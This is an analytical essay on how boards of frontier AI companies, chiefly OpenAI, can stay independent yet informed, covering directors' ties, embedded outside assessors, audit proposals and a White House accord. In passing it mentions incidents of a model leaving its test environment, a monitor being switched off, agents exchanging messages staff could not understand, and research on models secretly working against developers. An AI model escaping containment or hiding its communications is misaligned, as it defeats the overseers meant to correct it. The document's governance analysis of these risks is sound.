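In July 2026, OpenAI appointed David Vélez, CEO of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, CEO of the bank BNY, to both of its boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Bankers know how a regulated company reports to investors and supervisors, and OpenAI will need that knowledge if it lists its shares. Their experience would help less in judging whether a test environment can contain an AI model.

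Both men's companies are also large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website. The stock exchanges' tests might not count this as a tie. Under the NYSE's 2003 rule, BNY's dealings with OpenAI would have to exceed 2% of BNY's revenue. That revenue is roughly $20 billion a year, so BNY could spend almost $400 million a year with OpenAI before Vince failed that test.

Vélez and Vince can vote on the company's board, while Kolter and Christiano can only observe. The difference matters little for releases, which the committee can block, but it matters more for the company's budget and strategy, which determine how fast it trains new models and how many people it assigns to safety.

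### Does the overlap weaken the Foundation?

Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, notes that the other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board. It argues that directors can't reliably put a charitable mission first while also seeking a higher valuation for the company.

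The critics also point to directors' finances. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, documents from Musk's lawsuit show that Altman and D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, but many of the others have something to gain from its growth.

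Taylor's testimony gave the critics another argument. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he said that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He may have meant only that the Foundation does not run laboratories. But a chair who thinks of safety as the company's job may not ask what the Foundation needs in order to check the company's safety work.

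Walker's argument for a single board is the best answer to these objections. Directors who serve on both boards routinely hear about the company's plans, finances and problems. A wholly separate Foundation board would resemble a German supervisory board, whose members have less divided duties but know less about the company.

This answer is weaker for safety than for the rest of the Foundation's work. Kolter and Christiano can attend the company's board meetings without being directors, so the Foundation can hear the same discussions without sharing so many members. Serving on the company's board also does not help much if executives keep a matter off its agenda. The 2023 board had full authority over the company but, by Toner's account, did not get the information it needed.

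The duty to consider only the mission may not resolve the conflict either. In Fortune (2026), Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety because neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested that releasing AI broadly is one of the better ways to make it safe. A director who believed this could vote for a risky release without considering shareholders.

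In its earlier assessment from November 2025, Not For Private Gain still welcomed the duty as a critical foundation. Without it, a director who delayed a profitable model would have had to justify the cost to shareholders.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic tried to separate the job of providing independence from that of providing knowledge of the company. Under terms it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special shares that let it elect a growing number of the company's directors, eventually a majority. The trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic. They choose directors but cannot halt a release themselves.

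Christiano, one of the first five trustees, left in 2024 to join the government. The other trustees came mainly from charities and public policy, so the trust lost its most obvious technical expert. The board has the knowledge of the firm, since it includes two of Anthropic's founders: Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a former AI researcher, and Daniela Amodei, the president. By 2025, the trust had also appointed two outsiders to the board, Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix.

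The independence of Anthropic's trust is limited because its 2023 terms allow a large enough majority of shareholders to change them without the trustees' consent. If that clause survived Anthropic's later public listing, it could matter more now that the public owns shares.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, has more technical knowledge on its board than most companies. In 2025 the directors included the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and the chair was John Hennessy, a computer scientist who had been a director since 2004. He counts as independent under American rules, but a British board would have to explain why it still considered him independent after two decades. Page and Brin together held slightly more than half the shareholder votes, so the other directors could not have opposed them for long.

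Mark Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board and runs the company, and in 2025 he held about 60% of the votes, so the outside directors could not replace him. Several of them had the knowledge to advise him, having founded or invested in technology companies. One, Marc Andreessen, had been on the board since 2008 and invests heavily in AI.

| | Technical knowledge | Main ties | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
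| OpenAI (November 2026) | Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote on the company's board | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve on the company's board | Management, or the Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic (trust terms of 2023, directors in 2025) | Mostly Dario Amodei | Two founders are directors, but trustees have no financial stake | Management or the board, with the trust able only to change directors |
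| Alphabet (2025) | The founders, the chief executive and the chair | The founders hold a majority of votes | Management or the board, subject to the founders' votes |
| Meta (2025) | Zuckerberg and outside directors from technology companies | Zuckerberg holds a majority of votes | In practice, Zuckerberg |

At Alphabet and Meta, the people who understand the technology best also control the company. This mostly solves the problem of decision-makers lacking information, but it means nobody on the board could overrule them. If a founder at either company misjudged a model, his knowledge would make it harder for anyone to persuade him that he was wrong.

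Of the four, OpenAI's committee is the clearest attempt to give technically informed outsiders a veto. Its two experts depend on a right of access, and the public can't see whether or how they use it, though OpenAI has started to let outside assessors work inside the company. The Foundation could also lose some of its control over the company if OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

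## How could an AI company's board stay independent and still be informed?

A committee's power to halt a release is of little use if only the executives know which releases are dangerous. At a frontier AI company, there is probably a high chance that only the chief executive learns the facts. In the friendly-board model, shareholders then choose a board that he will talk to, even if it must be less independent.

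Taken literally, the model therefore recommends friendly boards for AI companies. But it counts only what shareholders gain and lose.

### When shareholders and executives want the same risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer is worth $500 billion. Releasing its new model has a 99% chance of earning $10 billion and a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs other people $2 trillion. Courts can take at most the whole company to compensate the victims.

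Shareholders expect to gain $9.9 billion and lose $5 billion from the release, so they want it, and so does a chief executive who owns shares. Victims' expected uncompensated losses are $15 billion, so shareholders and victims together expect to lose about $10 billion. A fully informed and independent board that acted for shareholders would still approve the release.

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, so they could in principle refuse. The model implies, however, that a chief executive will tell such a board less. In the earlier worked example, he wanted a safety margin 0.05 thinner than the shareholders' best. Suppose the public wants one 0.30 thicker than the shareholders' best, so that a board acting for the public disagrees with him by 0.35. With 0.35 in place of g, the formula for N gives a single range covering the whole scale, so he learns nothing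 from the board's advice. He therefore keeps quiet unless he hardly values control (b below 1/12, compared with 1 or 10 in the example).

If he stays silent, the board can find its own sources, which lowers c, or a rule can compel him to disclose what he knows. If the public's board is fully independent, its chance of imposing its choice rises from about 12% to about 21% when it has the facts.

That is still too low, because the chief executive makes the other decisions without useful advice. The public's expected loss is about 0.16, compared with 0.14 under the friendly board that shareholders would choose. The public does better with its own board only if that board prevails more than about a third of the time. A committee that can block a release by a simple vote might prevail that often, but one that must fight for every delay might not.

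A rule could require reports when a model leaves its test environment or someone switches off a monitor. But it would not have covered everything that went wrong at OpenAI in 2026, because the team that saw the agents' messages in May did not understand them and so could not have reported the danger. The board therefore also needs people who look for dangers that staff have not recognised.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

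On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they are:

- **Apollo Research**, which will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It is sending six people for four months.
- **METR**, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
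- **Transluce**, a nonprofit laboratory, which will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of whether its models deceive or manipulate people.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the inner workings of models and will help OpenAI to monitor and correct its training runs.

OpenAI controls most of what its outside assessors see. It approves Transluce's staff and decides on each request for more access, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and that it picks the employees Apollo Research may interview. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR sets its own priorities, but only within the one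 training run.

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

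These limits matter because of how the July attack on Hugging Face came about. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose earlier in development. Access to training runs therefore helps. But on 27 June staff advised that stopping the test "was not required", and an assessor would be more likely to find that judgement in their messages than in the model.

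OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. By early December, Apollo Research was complaining publicly. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

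The terms are still better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), when it reserved the right to review and approve what assessors published. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research says OpenAI cannot ask it to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

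The most useful term for the board is that the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee should therefore learn more than the public does, without relying on management's summary. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and can approach the committee directly if that fails.

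Goodfire's work is less likely to inform directors, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

### Audits that state how much they rely on the company

Brundage and colleagues want something closer to a financial audit. The auditor would choose the criteria and examine the whole company, including its governance records and its internal use of unreleased models. The board and executives would get the full report, and the public would get a shorter one.

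Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 is the best of current practice. At Level 2, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

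A director who can't follow the technical findings could still use the level, because it indicates how much of the conclusion depends on management's word. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire when one of them stops being true.

Several employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce helped write the proposal, and these organisations could expect more business if companies adopted it. The proposal does at least include a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

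### The White House accord and state law

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from both the internal teams and the external auditors and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

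The accord therefore gives directors direct access to the auditors. But it is a voluntary, single-page document, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as corporate self-policing. It also does not name a common auditor or a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. OpenAI says its embedded assessments are part of how it keeps its commitments under the accord.

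The wording requires the committee to be independent but does not require its members to understand AI. At Anthropic, an independent committee would have to exclude Dario Amodei, the board's main technical expert in 2025, and at Meta such a committee could not overrule Zuckerberg.

A law, rather than the company, could set the scope of an audit. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but the governor vetoed it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require an audit. A compulsory audit might become a compliance exercise, as supervision did at Silicon Valley Bank.

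### Employees who can reach the directors

The same California act gives directors another source of information. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

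A quarter can be too long to wait for an urgent warning. If someone at OpenAI had objected anonymously to the advice of 27 June, the company could have waited until after the attack to pass the objection on. Such warnings need a shorter deadline or a direct route to the committee's chair.

An AI company could provide that route through a permanent officer, by giving its head of safety testing the rights that Walker proposed for bank risk officers. This officer could read internal messages, follow up a doubtful answer the next day and explain a test result to the directors in person. The accord's internal team could do much of this work, but the accord does not cover who may dismiss the team's head.

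OpenAI's Foundation could also hire such people itself.

| Route | Does it reach the board directly? | Who sets the scope? | Can directors interpret it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Transluce's full findings do | OpenAI, though METR has freedom within one training run | Kolter and Christiano can, but few boards have anyone like them |
| Frontier AI audit, as proposed | Yes, in full | Mostly the auditor | In part, with help from the assurance level |
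| External auditor under the accord | Yes, through the independent committee | The company and the auditor it chooses | Only if the company appoints people who can |
| Audit required by law | Depends on the law | Legislators or a regulator | Depends on whether auditors write for directors or for the regulator |
| Risk officer or internal audit | Yes, if the committee protects the post | The officer and the committee | Usually, because they can question her |
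| Protected staff reports | Yes, but perhaps months later | The employee | Often only after someone checks the claim |

### How close should an assessor get?

After the July attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Since specialists could not review all the evidence themselves in six days, a director who spends six days a year on the role could not do so alone.

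A longer stay lets assessors learn which records matter and whom to ask, but it also gives them friends at the company and a reason to want another invitation. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on testing methods to stop models from scheming. That experience should help it find weaknesses, but it also creates a working relationship to protect. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but Goodfire's owners may still hope for another.

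The usual safeguards resemble the rules for independent directors. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for a cooling-off period, a compulsory wait before anyone moves from a company to its auditor or from the auditor to the company. OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Like the stock exchanges' three-year test, a cooling-off period excludes the people who know the company's current systems best.

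Payment is easier to deal with than access. Transluce is accepting no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. But an assessor that refuses money still depends on OpenAI for access, and may get less of it next time if it publishes harsh findings.

As in the friendly-board model, OpenAI's executives have a reason to limit what Transluce sees if a committee that can halt a release will read everything Transluce finds. They also have legitimate reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping dangerous models secure, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason explains a refusal.

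Transluce will publish its requests for access, say which ones OpenAI declined and explain how this affected its conclusions. The committee could require the same list from every assessor. Directors don't need to understand machine learning to ask executives why they declined a request.

### Why keep some insiders on the board?

Altman, the only OpenAI employee on either of its boards, may be the executive who has to answer that question. If he is mistaken or evasive, the other directors are unlikely to know.

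Assessors can only partly fill this gap, because they look at what their agreement covers and then leave. An insider may report a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement, as Sutskever did in 2023. Masulis and Mobbs also found evidence in favour of insiders with standing outside the firm, though only on performance and firm value.

A second insider would help little if she depended on the chief executive for her job. The head of safety testing would be a better choice than another founder, provided that the committee had to approve her dismissal. She would still probably own shares, and she might have to defend her own team's tests. She also couldn't answer questions that nobody at the company can answer. These limits are a reason to have only one or two such insiders on a mostly independent board.

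Companies that signed the accord could not give her a vote on the independent committee. If Adams and colleagues' argument about outsider-only committees applies here, she might then slant what she told the committee. A seat on the full board would give her a vote on budgets and strategy, and the committee could question her with and without the chief executive present.
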